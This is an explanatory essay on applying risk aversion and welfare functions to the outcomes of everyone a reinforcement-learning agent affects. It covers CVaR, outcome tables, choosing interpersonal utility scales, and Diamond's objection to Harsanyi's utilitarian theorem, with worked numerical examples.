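# Applying risk aversion to the outcomes of everyone an agent affects

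## Risk measures, welfare functions and the harm a single return leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software agents that choose actions to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to the chance of a bad outcome, which usually means a low reward for the agent itself. This does nothing to prevent a rare accident that would greatly harm someone else but leave the agent's reward unchanged. One proposed remedy is for the designer to record an outcome for every party, meaning anyone whose outcome the agent's actions can change, and apply the risk aversion to all of those outcomes together. The idea draws on welfare economics, where people have argued for decades about how to judge a risky policy that affects many individuals, and most of their disagreements apply here too.

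### Return and risk

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026) defines it in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a distribution over starting states. At every step, the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions.

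The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, usually with a discount:

$$Z=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, three rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Because the moves between states are random, the same policy can get a high return on one run and a low return on the next. An ordinary agent maximises the average return.

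A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number, its score. The average is one such measure, and a risk-averse agent uses another that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, list the properties that most standard risk measures share, two of which matter here. A risk measure is monotone if a random quantity that is at least as large as another in every case also scores at least as high. It is translation-invariant if adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score.

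The risk measure that comes up most in this literature is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average outcome over the worst given share of cases, say the worst 5%. Its appeal is easy to see in the training of chatbots. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that if training only limits average harm, many safe answers can offset a rare terrible one. They train a single model that takes the share as an input, so that a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. With $\alpha$ as the worst share, they write CVaR as

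$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]\right\}$$

where $(\eta-Z)_+$ is the amount by which $Z$ falls short of $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The number $\eta$ acts as a threshold for the bad tail. The formula starts from the threshold and subtracts the average shortfall below it, scaled up by $1/\alpha$ because only that share of cases counts. At $\alpha=1$ this is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. (Conventions differ. Benyamine and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the confidence level, so the worst 5% is $\alpha=0.95$ in their notation.)

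### A cautious agent and its neighbour

Suppose an agent must choose between two policies. Policy A earns it 10 for certain but carries a 1% chance that a neighbour loses 1,000. Policy B earns it 9 and harms nobody.

A risk-averse agent that considers only its own return picks A. Its return is 10 under A and 9 under B in every case, so any monotone risk measure ranks A at least as high as B, and translation invariance then puts A ahead by exactly 1. This holds however cautious the agent is. CVaR over the worst 5% gives 10 for A and 9 for B, and so does the worst case. Subtracting a penalty for variance doesn't give a monotone measure, but it also favours A by 1 because the agent's return doesn't vary under either policy. All of the risk in this example falls on the neighbour, whose loss is not part of the return.

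The omission problem is that harm left out of the objective has no effect on what the agent chooses. This is an old worry in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The problem arises whether the agent maximises an average or a CVaR.

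Much of the research that followed tried to make agents avoid side effects in general. *Be Considerate* (2021) treats that as an imperfect proxy for avoiding harm to others, since the same effect can be good for one agent and bad for another. Some of the side-effect methods it discusses count only how an action changes the agent's own future abilities. In the example above, those methods would again miss the harm to the neighbour, unless the accident also limited what the agent could do later.

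### Adding the neighbour's row

The alternative is to include the neighbour's outcomes. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, models a risky policy as a grid. Each row is a person the policy affects, each column is a possible state of the world with its probability, and each cell holds that person's outcome in that state. Bovens has food safety in mind, such as whether to regulate raw milk, but the grid suits any decision under risk. We call this grid an outcome table. The table below shows the outcomes for both policies, with two summary columns added.

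| Policy | Party | No accident (99%) | Accident (1%) | Average | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | Neighbour | 0 | −1,000 | −10 | −200 |
| B | Agent | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | Neighbour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −200 is the neighbour's average outcome in the worst 5% of cases under A. That 5% consists of the 1% in which the accident happens and 4% in which nothing happens, so the average is (1% × −1,000 + 4% × 0) / 5% = −200. The formula gives the same result at the best threshold, $\eta=0$, where it equals $0-\frac{1}{0.05}(0.01\times 1{,}000)=-200$.

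Anyone checking this sum against the literature could get the wrong answer, because many papers, including *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the 5% quantile. That definition works for continuous distributions, a condition that *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) states, but it goes wrong when probability is concentrated on individual values. The neighbour's 5% quantile is 0 and every outcome is at or below 0, so the formula averages the whole distribution and gives −10, which understates the tail loss twentyfold.

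Adding up the rows using averages gives 10 − 10 = 0 for A and 9 for B. Using the worst 5% gives 10 − 200 = −190 for A and still 9 for B. Both totals reverse the ranking, putting B above A.

The choice reverses even without risk aversion, so in this example the extra row is enough to change it. The risk measure makes a difference when the harm is smaller. Let the neighbour's possible loss be $L$ instead of 1,000. An agent that maximises the average total prefers A whenever $L$ is below 100, because a 1% chance of losing 100 lowers the average total by 1, exactly what the agent gains by choosing A. With CVaR over the worst 5%, the cut-off drops to 5. For any loss between 5 and 100, both agents count the neighbour's loss, but only the risk-averse one gives up a point of reward to remove the danger. Whether it should is debatable. At $L=6$, it gives up a sure gain of 1 to spare the neighbour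 an expected loss of 0.06, which looks excessive.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function is a rule that turns the outcomes of several parties into one number. Adding the two rows together meant choosing the simplest such rule, the sum. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives two basic requirements for a welfare function. It should be monotone, here meaning that a gain to one party never lowers welfare if nobody else loses, and symmetric, meaning that swapping the names of the parties doesn't change the result.

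The sum passes both tests, but it lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. Suppose the accident in which the neighbour loses 1,000 also gives 1,000 to somebody across the street. The total under A is now 10 in every state, so every monotone, translation-invariant risk measure on that total selects A again, even though the table now includes the neighbour's loss and the neighbour faces the same danger as before.

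A welfare function with some inequality aversion, which values a gain more when it goes to a worse-off party, blocks this. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one that sorts the parties from worst off to best off and gives the largest weight to the worst off. With two parties and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, outcomes of 0 and 10 score 3, while outcomes of 5 and 5 score 5, although both pairs sum to 10. In the limit, where the worst-off party gets all the weight, the accident state is worth −1,000 whatever happens across the street.

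Inequality aversion and risk aversion are separate attitudes, although the same mathematics can express both. Bovens squares the average of the square roots. This values a fair gamble between $16 and $4 at $9, slightly less than the expected $10, which expresses mild risk aversion. It also gives $9 when one person holds $16 and another holds $4, which expresses mild inequality aversion. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible outcome, risk aversion applies along a row and inequality aversion applies down a column. A designer can want strong risk aversion without wanting strong inequality aversion, or the reverse.

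To use these methods in reinforcement learning, the agent needs a vector reward, which has a separate number for each party. Siddique and colleagues define a Markov decision process with such a reward. Its return is a list of totals, one per party, and the welfare function turns that list into a single number.

If outcomes are simply summed, a designer can do without a vector by subtracting 1,000 from the agent's ordinary reward when the accident happens. The agent's return under A would then be 10 in 99% of cases and −990 in the rest, its CVaR would be −190, and the agent would pick B. Most designers already do something like this. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach for a water reservoir. The engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power and a smaller penalty whenever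 farmers go short of water, then adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer is making trade-offs that belong to other people, such as a government. A single number also makes decisions hard to explain, since a robot asked why it hit the vase could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. They add that a single reward may be unable to express a concern for fair outcomes among several participants. The case of the person across the street supports this, because risk aversion cannot separate losses from gains once they have been added together.

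### The proposal

The proposal uses an outcome table with one row for each party whose outcome the agent's actions can change and one for the agent's own task, all scored on a common scale. The agent evaluates each policy by applying a risk measure and a welfare function to the whole table, then chooses the policy with the best result. A rare disaster for a bystander therefore affects the choice in much the same way as a rare disaster for the agent's own task.

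Versions of this approach already exist outside reinforcement learning. In finance, regulators and researchers first measured each institution's risk separately and later turned to measures for the whole system. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2016) studies a family of measures that combine all firms' profits and losses within each state, then apply an ordinary risk measure to the result. *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty* (2024) maximises the CVaR of welfare in allocation problems where the value of each match is uncertain, using both a sum and an egalitarian rule to measure welfare. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) applies the same kind of risk aversion to a social planner's choice of policy. These examples show that the approach is workable, at least where somebody can supply the table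 of outcomes.

A table, unlike a single row, requires a choice about the order of operations. An ex ante criterion first values each party's prospect over all the states and then combines the parties. An ex post criterion first combines the parties within each state and then values the result over all the states. Bovens notes that the name "ex post" is misleading, since this valuation also happens before anyone knows which state will come about. Both orders give −190 for the original two rows because the agent's row never varies, but in general their results differ. Researchers disagree about which order to use. Siddique and colleagues maximise the welfare of expected returns and argue that expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment, while *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* maximises expected welfare.

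The order is one of several choices the designer has to make. Another is who gets a row in the table, since harm to anyone left out isn't counted, just as the neighbour's wasn't at the start. The designer also has to explain what makes the neighbour's −1,000 comparable with the agent's 10. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009), like much of the economics, assumes that such comparisons are possible. If one of two neighbours must bear a loss, the designer has to decide whether tossing a coin is any better than picking the victim outright. If a hundred neighbours each face a 1% risk, the designer has to decide whether it matters if the accidents happen singly or all at once. A rule like the sorted one above also complicates training, because the best next action can depend on what each party has already received, which the current state may not record. All of the arithmetic here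 also assumes that the designer knows what the neighbour wants.

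## Deciding who counts and putting their outcomes on one scale

Before an agent can use an outcome table, somebody has to fill it in. The designer needs a list of parties, a measure of how each one fares, and a scale that makes the numbers in different rows comparable. (The table must also show which outcomes happen together, which matters for the formulas in a later section.)

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of AI that follows a society's combined ethical views into three decisions: standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out each one's values), and aggregation (how to combine those values). Baum argues that such a system can't work out for itself whose views to follow, because any process for deciding who counts has to start with some list of participants. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted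 to give it to them.

Filling in an outcome table is easier in one respect than combining people's moral views, because the designer needs to know how people fare but not what they think is right. Baum has to consider excluding murderers because their views might corrupt the result, whereas a designer can count an injury to a murderer without adopting the murderer's ethics. The designer can also give young children a row in the table, although they cannot vote. Most of the other difficulties Baum raises remain.

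### Who gets a row

One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants. Driving fast benefits the occupants, but the extra pollution harms nearly everyone else. Baum cites research that found energy efficiency per mile varies by 13% depending on how the car is programmed, which adds up to an enormous amount of energy across a global fleet.

Future people may far outnumber everyone alive, but adding them to the list does not ensure that their outcomes carry much weight. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, a harm 50 steps from now keeps about 0.5% of its weight. Studies of human behaviour give a designer little guidance on a better rate. Baum reports a review of 41 studies whose estimates ran from −6%, which gives the future more weight than the present, to infinity, which gives it none. Much of the spread seems to come from differences in method.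 Some future people will also exist only if the agent acts in a certain way, so the number of people to count depends on its policy. The standard results in welfare economics assume a fixed population, but Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, point to extensions that allow it to vary.

Animals can't answer questionnaires. Baum mentions observing their behaviour or scanning their brains, though interpreting either takes sweeping assumptions. For beings that nobody can observe, the only method may be a proxy, somebody else's estimate of what they would want. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) simulate sea otters and their prey, the northern abalone, and avoid having to measure what the animals want by treating each species as one party whose outcome is its rescaled population density.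 Individual otters therefore don't count separately, and controlling the otters, one of the agent's five actions, counts as a harm only through its effect on density.

The same paper treats the four roads at a junction as parties and scores each by the total time that cars spend waiting on it. If thirty cars have each waited 1 minute on one road and a single car has waited 20 minutes on another, the totals are 30 and 20 minutes, so a rule that favours the worst-off party favours the road with thirty cars. That may well be right, but the designer simply added up the drivers' waiting times on each road and applied inequality aversion only between roads.

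How the designer groups people can decide which policy wins. For example, one policy might give four people 1, 5, 5 and 9, while another gives each of them 4. Judged by the lowest individual outcome, the second policy wins, 4 to 1. If the designer pairs the person on 1 with the person on 9 and averages each pair, the first policy scores 5 and 5 and wins. Pairing the person on 1 with someone on 5 gives averages of 3 and 7, so the second policy wins again. Baum makes a similar point about electoral districts, where moving a boundary can change the winner. Giving every individual a row avoids this but makes the table much bigger.

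### What the numbers measure

The numbers could measure income, health, or how far people get what they want. In the earlier raw milk example, a ban costs farmers income and spares other people infections. Measuring only income would capture the farmers' losses but reduce an infection to lost wages and medical bills, while measuring only health would leave out most of what the farmers lose. Preferences cover both, but they are harder to observe, and people sometimes want things that are bad for them. Blackorby and Bossert recommend a comprehensive notion of well-being, and they don't assume that people's preferences match it, even when those people are fully informed.

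An agent's behavior also depends on how it measures people's values. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would speed if it learned her values from her driving, but save energy if it learned them from a questionnaire.

Economists often use a person's choices between gambles to put numbers on outcomes. If somebody is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B lies halfway between A and C on that person's scale. This fixes the relative sizes of the gaps but leaves the zero and the unit arbitrary. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that if adding up people's numbers ranks policies correctly with one choice of scales, it will generally rank them incorrectly with another. Greaves mainly asks whether such numbers measure well-being at all. Sen and Weymark object that nobody has shown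 this, and Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantity attached to it before decision theory offered one. The dispute matters in practice for a risk-averse agent because people who dislike gambles give answers that already shrink the value of large gains, so a designer who applies CVaR to those numbers may be counting some of the same caution twice.

Using money as the common unit for people's welfare can mislead, as Caradonna and Raines (2026) show in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They compare two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Adding up each household's welfare in money at reference prices can rank one reform higher, while adding up utilities that share a unit in the paper's stricter sense ranks the other higher.

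Their test for a shared unit uses a transfer, an operation $\varphi_t$ that adds $t$ units of some good to a situation $x$. People's utilities share the unit if the transfer raises every one of them by exactly $t$:

$$u_i(\varphi_t(x))=u_i(x)+t\quad\text{for every person } i$$

The good can be a physical commodity or something more abstract, such as a proportional increase in everything. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that equal numbers correspond to equal feelings. If several units pass the test, the designer has to choose one.

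### Units, levels and zeros

The welfare function determines how much the designer must be able to compare different parties' outcomes. Suppose policy X gives two parties outcomes of 10 and 2, and policy Y gives them 6 and 3. The table below ranks X and Y by the sum, the minimum and the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' outcomes together. Everyone's situation stays the same from row to row, but the numbers for party 2 change, as they would if the designer switched currencies or started counting from a different point.

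| Party 2's scale | X | Y | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 2) | (6, 3) | X (12 to 9) | Y (3 to 2) | X (20 to 18) |
| Multiplied by 5 | (10, 10) | (6, 15) | Y (21 to 20) | X (10 to 6) | X (100 to 90) |
| Original minus 1 | (10, 1) | (6, 2) | X (11 to 8) | Y (2 to 1) | Y (12 to 10) |
| Original plus 5 | (10, 7) | (6, 8) | X (17 to 14) | X (7 to 6) | X (70 to 48) |

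Adding the outcomes means weighing party 1's loss of 4 under Y against party 2's gain of 1, so both must be measured in the same units. Moving the zero point of either party's scale doesn't change which option has the higher total, but multiplying party 2's outcomes by more than 4 gives Y the higher total.

The minimum depends on who is worst off, so outcome levels must be comparable across parties. Multiplying party 2's numbers by more than 3, or adding more than 4 to them, makes party 1's 6 the lowest figure under either policy, and X then has the higher minimum.

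The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from X to Y cuts party 1's outcome to 60% of what it was and raises party 2's to 150%, so welfare falls, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Changing the unit of a party's scale doesn't affect these percentages, but moving its zero does. If we subtract 1 from party 2's outcomes, the move to Y doubles party 2's outcome from 1 to 2, and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 favours Y. Subtracting slightly more than 0.5 would have been enough to reverse the ranking.

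Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, use these differences to choose a welfare function for systems such as power grids. The designer first works out which comparisons are defensible, then picks a rule that needs only those. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) sets out an earlier form of this procedure. The next table lists what each rule needs, where $u_i$ is party $i$'s outcome and every multiplier $a$ or $a_i$ is positive. It includes the sorted rule from the previous section, which gives the worst-off party the largest weight.

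| Rule | Changes that never affect the ranking | What the designer must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $u_i\to a\,u_i+b_i$ | One party's gain with another's loss |
| Minimum | $u_i\to f(u_i)$, with the same increasing $f$ for all | Who is worse off |
| Nash product | $u_i\to a_i\,u_i$ | Each party's outcome with its own zero |
| Sorted weights | $u_i\to a\,u_i+b$ | Both gains and levels |

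A welfare function must compare outcomes between parties if it is to treat them alike and count it as an improvement when everyone gains. Blackorby and Bossert present a theorem showing that no welfare function can do both if the designer can change each party's unit and zero independently without affecting the ranking.

An example with two parties shows why. Treating them alike makes (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally good. Suppose we relabel party 1's scale so that 1 stays at 1 and 2 becomes 3, and party 2's so that 2 stays at 2 and 1 becomes 1.5. This leaves (1, 2) unchanged and turns (2, 1) into (3, 1.5). If only the labels have changed, (1, 2) and (3, 1.5) must also be equally good. But then (3, 1.5) is no better than (2, 1), since both are as good as (1, 2), even though (3, 1.5) gives both parties more.

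The product escapes because each party's zero stays tied to a particular outcome, which Hall and colleagues call the benchmark. It still compares the parties, but less visibly, which makes it tempting to a designer who would rather not compare them. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of logarithms, and in Caradonna and Raines's framework that sum also has a common unit, a proportional gain above zero. Raising party 1 from 10 to 20 counts as much as raising party 2 from 2 to 4. Caradonna and Raines show that the product, the ordinary sum of gamble-based utilities and the sum of utilities rescaled to a common range all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit.

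Scale also interacts with standing. In the sum, having $k$ identical copies of party 2 is equivalent to multiplying party 2's numbers by $k$. Changing units doesn't affect which option the product favors, but adding one duplicate of party 2 switches it to Y, because 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 is greater than 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. Adding copies doesn't change the minimum. Baum raises the problem for AI systems with standing, since anyone could copy the software until it outnumbered humanity. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a later paper by Baum for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, adds that people could deliberately manipulate the result, even by changing who makes up society.

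### How designers set the scale

A common shortcut is to divide each party's outcomes by their range, so that every scale has the same length. Hall and colleagues show that an irrelevant option can then change how two others rank. In their example, lower numbers are better. Option x gives two parties 2 and 4, option y gives them 4 and 2, and option z gives them 3 each. Both ranges are 2, so x and y have equal totals. If z's numbers change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6. The total for x is then 4/3 and the total for y is 5/3, so x ranks above y although neither option has changed. In reinforcement learning, rankings could shift during training for the same reason if the designer estimates the ranges from what the agent has tried so far.

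Normalising causes a worse problem when disasters are rare. In the earlier example, the agent's outcome was 10 or 9 and the neighbour's was 0 or −1,000. Rescaling both sets of outcomes to run from 0 to 1 makes the neighbour's catastrophe count exactly as much as the agent's single point of reward. Policy A, the dangerous one, then scores 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 on average and policy B scores 1, so the agent again prefers A even though the neighbour's outcomes are included. A also scores higher under CVaR over the worst 5%, by 1.8 to 1, and an agent that looks only at the worst case is indifferent between the two policies.

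Another approach is to ask people. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, model each person's utilities from choices between pairs of options, using data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. They assume that a person chooses option $y$ over $y'$ with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(y)-u(y'))}}$$

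and they combine people with a weighted sum. The formula gives every person's utility a unit, but the unit depends on how consistently that person chooses. Somebody who picks an option 90% of the time gets a utility gap of 2.2, and somebody who picks it 60% of the time gets 0.41. With equal weights, the first person counts more than five times as much, which is about the size of the rescaling that reversed the sum above. The first person may care more, or may just answer more carefully. The data also concern how people think a system should behave, and somebody's opinion about kidney allocation is not a record of how any patient fares.

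Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's zero at the result of choosing randomly between the two options. The choice of zero doesn't affect which option has the larger sum, but it matters for the limits they also consider on harm to individuals or groups. A threshold at zero would mean that nobody does worse than under the random choice, whatever unit is used for each person. A threshold of −1 would need a common unit to represent the same loss for everyone.

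Zeros matter most when outcomes are multiplied. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training chatbots, scores an answer by multiplying the user's welfare by the language model's own welfare and taking the square root, so the score is zero if either welfare is zero. In the earlier example, the neighbour's outcome is 0 when no accident happens, so the product is then 0 under both policies, however well the agent does. Worse, if an accident left two neighbours with outcomes of −1,000 each, the two negatives would multiply to give a large positive score.

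Hall and colleagues therefore require a benchmark that is worse for every party than anything else that can happen, such as a complete loss of service. That is reasonable for a power grid. The worst outcome is hard to identify when harms are open-ended, and a designer who sets a very low benchmark as a precaution makes the agent less safe. If the neighbour's scale starts at −1,000,000, losing 1,000 is a drop of only 0.1%, while the agent's move from 9 to 10 is a gain of 11%. The product would then favour policy A even if the accident were certain.

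An imperfect measurement is sometimes good enough. Hall and colleagues consider a grid operator that must limit the output of households with solar panels. The operator doesn't know what electricity is worth to each household, partly because that depends on how much the household itself uses. But once a household is exporting power, each extra unit is worth only what it earns from the sale. If the benchmark is zero exports, the operator can use the product to rank allocations correctly from the exported power alone, even if the value of a sale differs between households.

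A wrong scale affects who gets served. In a simulation by Hall and colleagues, a server divides a fixed amount of transmission power among three video streams, with frame rate standing in for each viewer's utility. Maximising the sum of the utilities gives all the power to the viewers who can use it most efficiently, which makes sense only if a frame is worth the same to everyone. Maximising the minimum pushes the frame rates towards equality, however inefficient that is. Maximising the product gives each viewer equal power until a stream reaches its full frame rate.

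Their study of a bus network shows how much an allocation can depend on the starting point from which utility is measured. The operator runs 6 buses in a city and 3 in a suburb, and has 4 spares to allocate. Each zone's utility is the total waiting time that the spares save its travellers. One extra bus saves each city traveller about 0.7 minutes and each suburban traveller 2.5. Maximising the sum of utilities still sends the first spare to the city if the city has more than 3.5 times as many travellers, and in the simulation the city gets more of the spares. Maximising the minimum narrows the gap by favouring whichever zone has gained less. But because utility measures gains, both zones start at zero, even though the average wait is 5 minutes in the city and 10 in the suburb. If the designer had based utility on each traveller's average wait instead, maximising the minimum would have sent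 the first three spares to the suburb.

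## Whether fair chances matter: Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Even a complete outcome table doesn't settle whether a party's chances matter in themselves. If one of two neighbours must bear a loss, tossing a coin gives both the same chance of escaping it, but one of them still bears it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem which implies that tossing the coin makes nothing better. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to argue against one of the theorem's assumptions.

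### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Preferences over lotteries obey expected utility theory if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list four axioms behind the theory in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Two require that any two lotteries are comparable and that the comparisons are transitive. A third, continuity, rules out lotteries so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of one outweighs everything else. The fourth, independence, requires that giving two lotteries the same chance of being replaced by a third doesn't change which of the two is better.

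Harsanyi's theorem has three conditions, which Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out as follows. Each individual's preferences over lotteries obey expected utility theory. Society's preferences, meaning the planner's ranking, obey it too. Finally, the planner respects the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. It follows that society ranks every lottery $p$ by a weighted sum,

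$$W(p)=a_1U_1(p)+\dots+a_nU_n(p)+b$$

where $U_i(p)$ is person $i$'s expected utility and every weight $a_i$ is positive. The conditions don't make the weights equal, so a planner who wants to treat people alike has to add that separately.

To explain why the sum appears, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, each get a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann's utility for an apple is $a$ and Bob's for a strawberry is $s$. Society's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. The task is to find $x$, society's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

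Suppose a coin toss decides who gets which fruit, and there are two ways to set it up. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so the Pareto principle implies that society is indifferent between them. The first toss is worth $x/2$ to society, and the second is worth half the sum of society's utilities for its two outcomes, so $x$ must equal that sum.

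In each of those outcomes, one person has a coconut for certain, so society follows the other person's preferences. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a chance $a$ of a banana. If society's utility for Ann having a banana and Bob a coconut is $w$, then its utility for Ann having an apple and Bob a coconut is $aw$. The same reasoning gives $sv$ for Bob, where $v$ is society's utility for Bob having the banana and Ann the coconut. Therefore $x=aw+sv$. With $a=0.6$, $s=0.5$ and equal weights $w=v=0.5$, $x$ is 0.55.

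Diamond objects to the independence axiom. Some people would instead object to the comparison of the two tosses, because the second always leaves one person with a coconut while the other does better.

The theorem also links aversion to risk in well-being with aversion to inequality in well-being, so a designer who accepts it can't set the two separately. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if society doesn't care who has which level of well-being, everyone's utility must be essentially the same function of well-being. If that function is the square root, as in Bovens's example, society's aversion to inequality must be exactly as strong as each person's aversion to risk.

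All of this assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that the conditions generally contradict each other if people differ in both their utilities and their beliefs. An outcome table avoids the contradiction by giving each state a single probability, which means overruling anyone who would assign a different one.

### Diamond's case

In Diamond's 1967 example, two people, A and B, have equal claims to one indivisible good. A planner can give it to A or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

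| Policy | Party | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give it to A | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The expected utilities add up to 1 under both policies, so a planner who follows Harsanyi and weights people equally is indifferent. Diamond thinks the toss is better because it gives B a "fair shake".

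The indifference follows from independence. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, state the axiom for any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and any probability $\alpha$ above zero, with $\succsim$ meaning "is at least as good as":

$$p\succsim q\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\;\succsim\;\alpha q+(1-\alpha)r$$

1. Let $p$ give the good to A for certain and $q$ give it to B for certain. Their claims are equal, so society is indifferent between $p$ and $q$.
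2. Mix each of them half and half with $p$, so that $r=p$ and $\alpha=0.5$. By independence, society is still indifferent.
3. Mixing $p$ with $p$ is just $p$. Mixing $q$ with $p$ is the fair coin toss.
4. Society is therefore indifferent between giving the good to A and tossing the coin.

With $\alpha=0.01$, the same steps show that a biased coin toss giving A a 99% chance is also as good as either policy.

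Replacing expected utility with another treatment of risk may not help. Mongin and Pivato point out that a much weaker principle is enough to cause the conflict. This principle, statewise dominance, holds that a policy is at least as good overall if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Exactly one person gets the good in every state under both policies, so a planner who accepts statewise dominance and treats A and B alike must rank the policies equally. This affects any design that scores all the parties together within each state and then applies a monotone risk measure. For example, the total is 1 in both states under both policies, so its CVaR is also 1 under both. Scoring each state by its worst-off party gives 0 under both.

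The example assumes that the planner can compare how well off A and B are, not just their gains and losses, a point Mongin and Pivato credit to the economist Amartya Sen. If B would be far better off without the good than A would be with it, few people would insist on tossing a coin.

Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin thought the crew should have drawn lots, partly because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". Only the first reason requires fair chances to matter in themselves. A follower of Harsanyi can accept the second, because favouritism and bribery do harm apart from making the chances unfair.

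### Replies that keep the independence axiom

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article, arguing that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality and that a planner should meet the same standards as any rational individual, including independence. Mongin and Pivato agree with Sen that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what rationality requires. They also mention economist Mark Machina's example of a mother with one present and two children who would rather draw lots than choose between them. Expected utility theory can't represent her preference, but Machina considers it rational.

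Harsanyi added that anyone who finds the sum too unequal should reject the Pareto condition and keep the rationality axioms. That doesn't help with Diamond's case, because the four steps above never use the Pareto condition.

The philosopher John Broome proposed counting the unfairness as part of the outcome. If B loses without ever having had a chance, that may be worse for B than losing a fair toss. Suppose the difference is 0.2. Giving the good to A then produces utilities of 1 and −0.2, which total 0.8. The toss produces a total of 1 whichever way the coin lands, so the sum now favours the toss. This doesn't violate independence, because step 3 no longer works. Mixing "A gets it outright" with "B gets it outright" doesn't describe a fair toss, in which nobody gets it outright.

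This approach makes the utility numbers harder to interpret. When A gets the good, B's utility is 0 or −0.2 depending on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, so the designer can't fill in one cell without looking at the others. A 60–40 toss presumably needs its own penalty. Designers also have no obvious way to measure the 0.2. If they can set it to match whatever they already believe about lotteries, the axiom no longer constrains them much.

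Broome's proposal also causes trouble for Harsanyi's proof. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the proof relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that the planner can freely recombine different people's outcomes. They consider this harmless because ethical theory can deal with merely logically possible cases. But "lost without having had a chance" isn't a logically possible result of a lottery in which the person had a chance. Other proofs don't need the assumption, though the weights may then not be unique.

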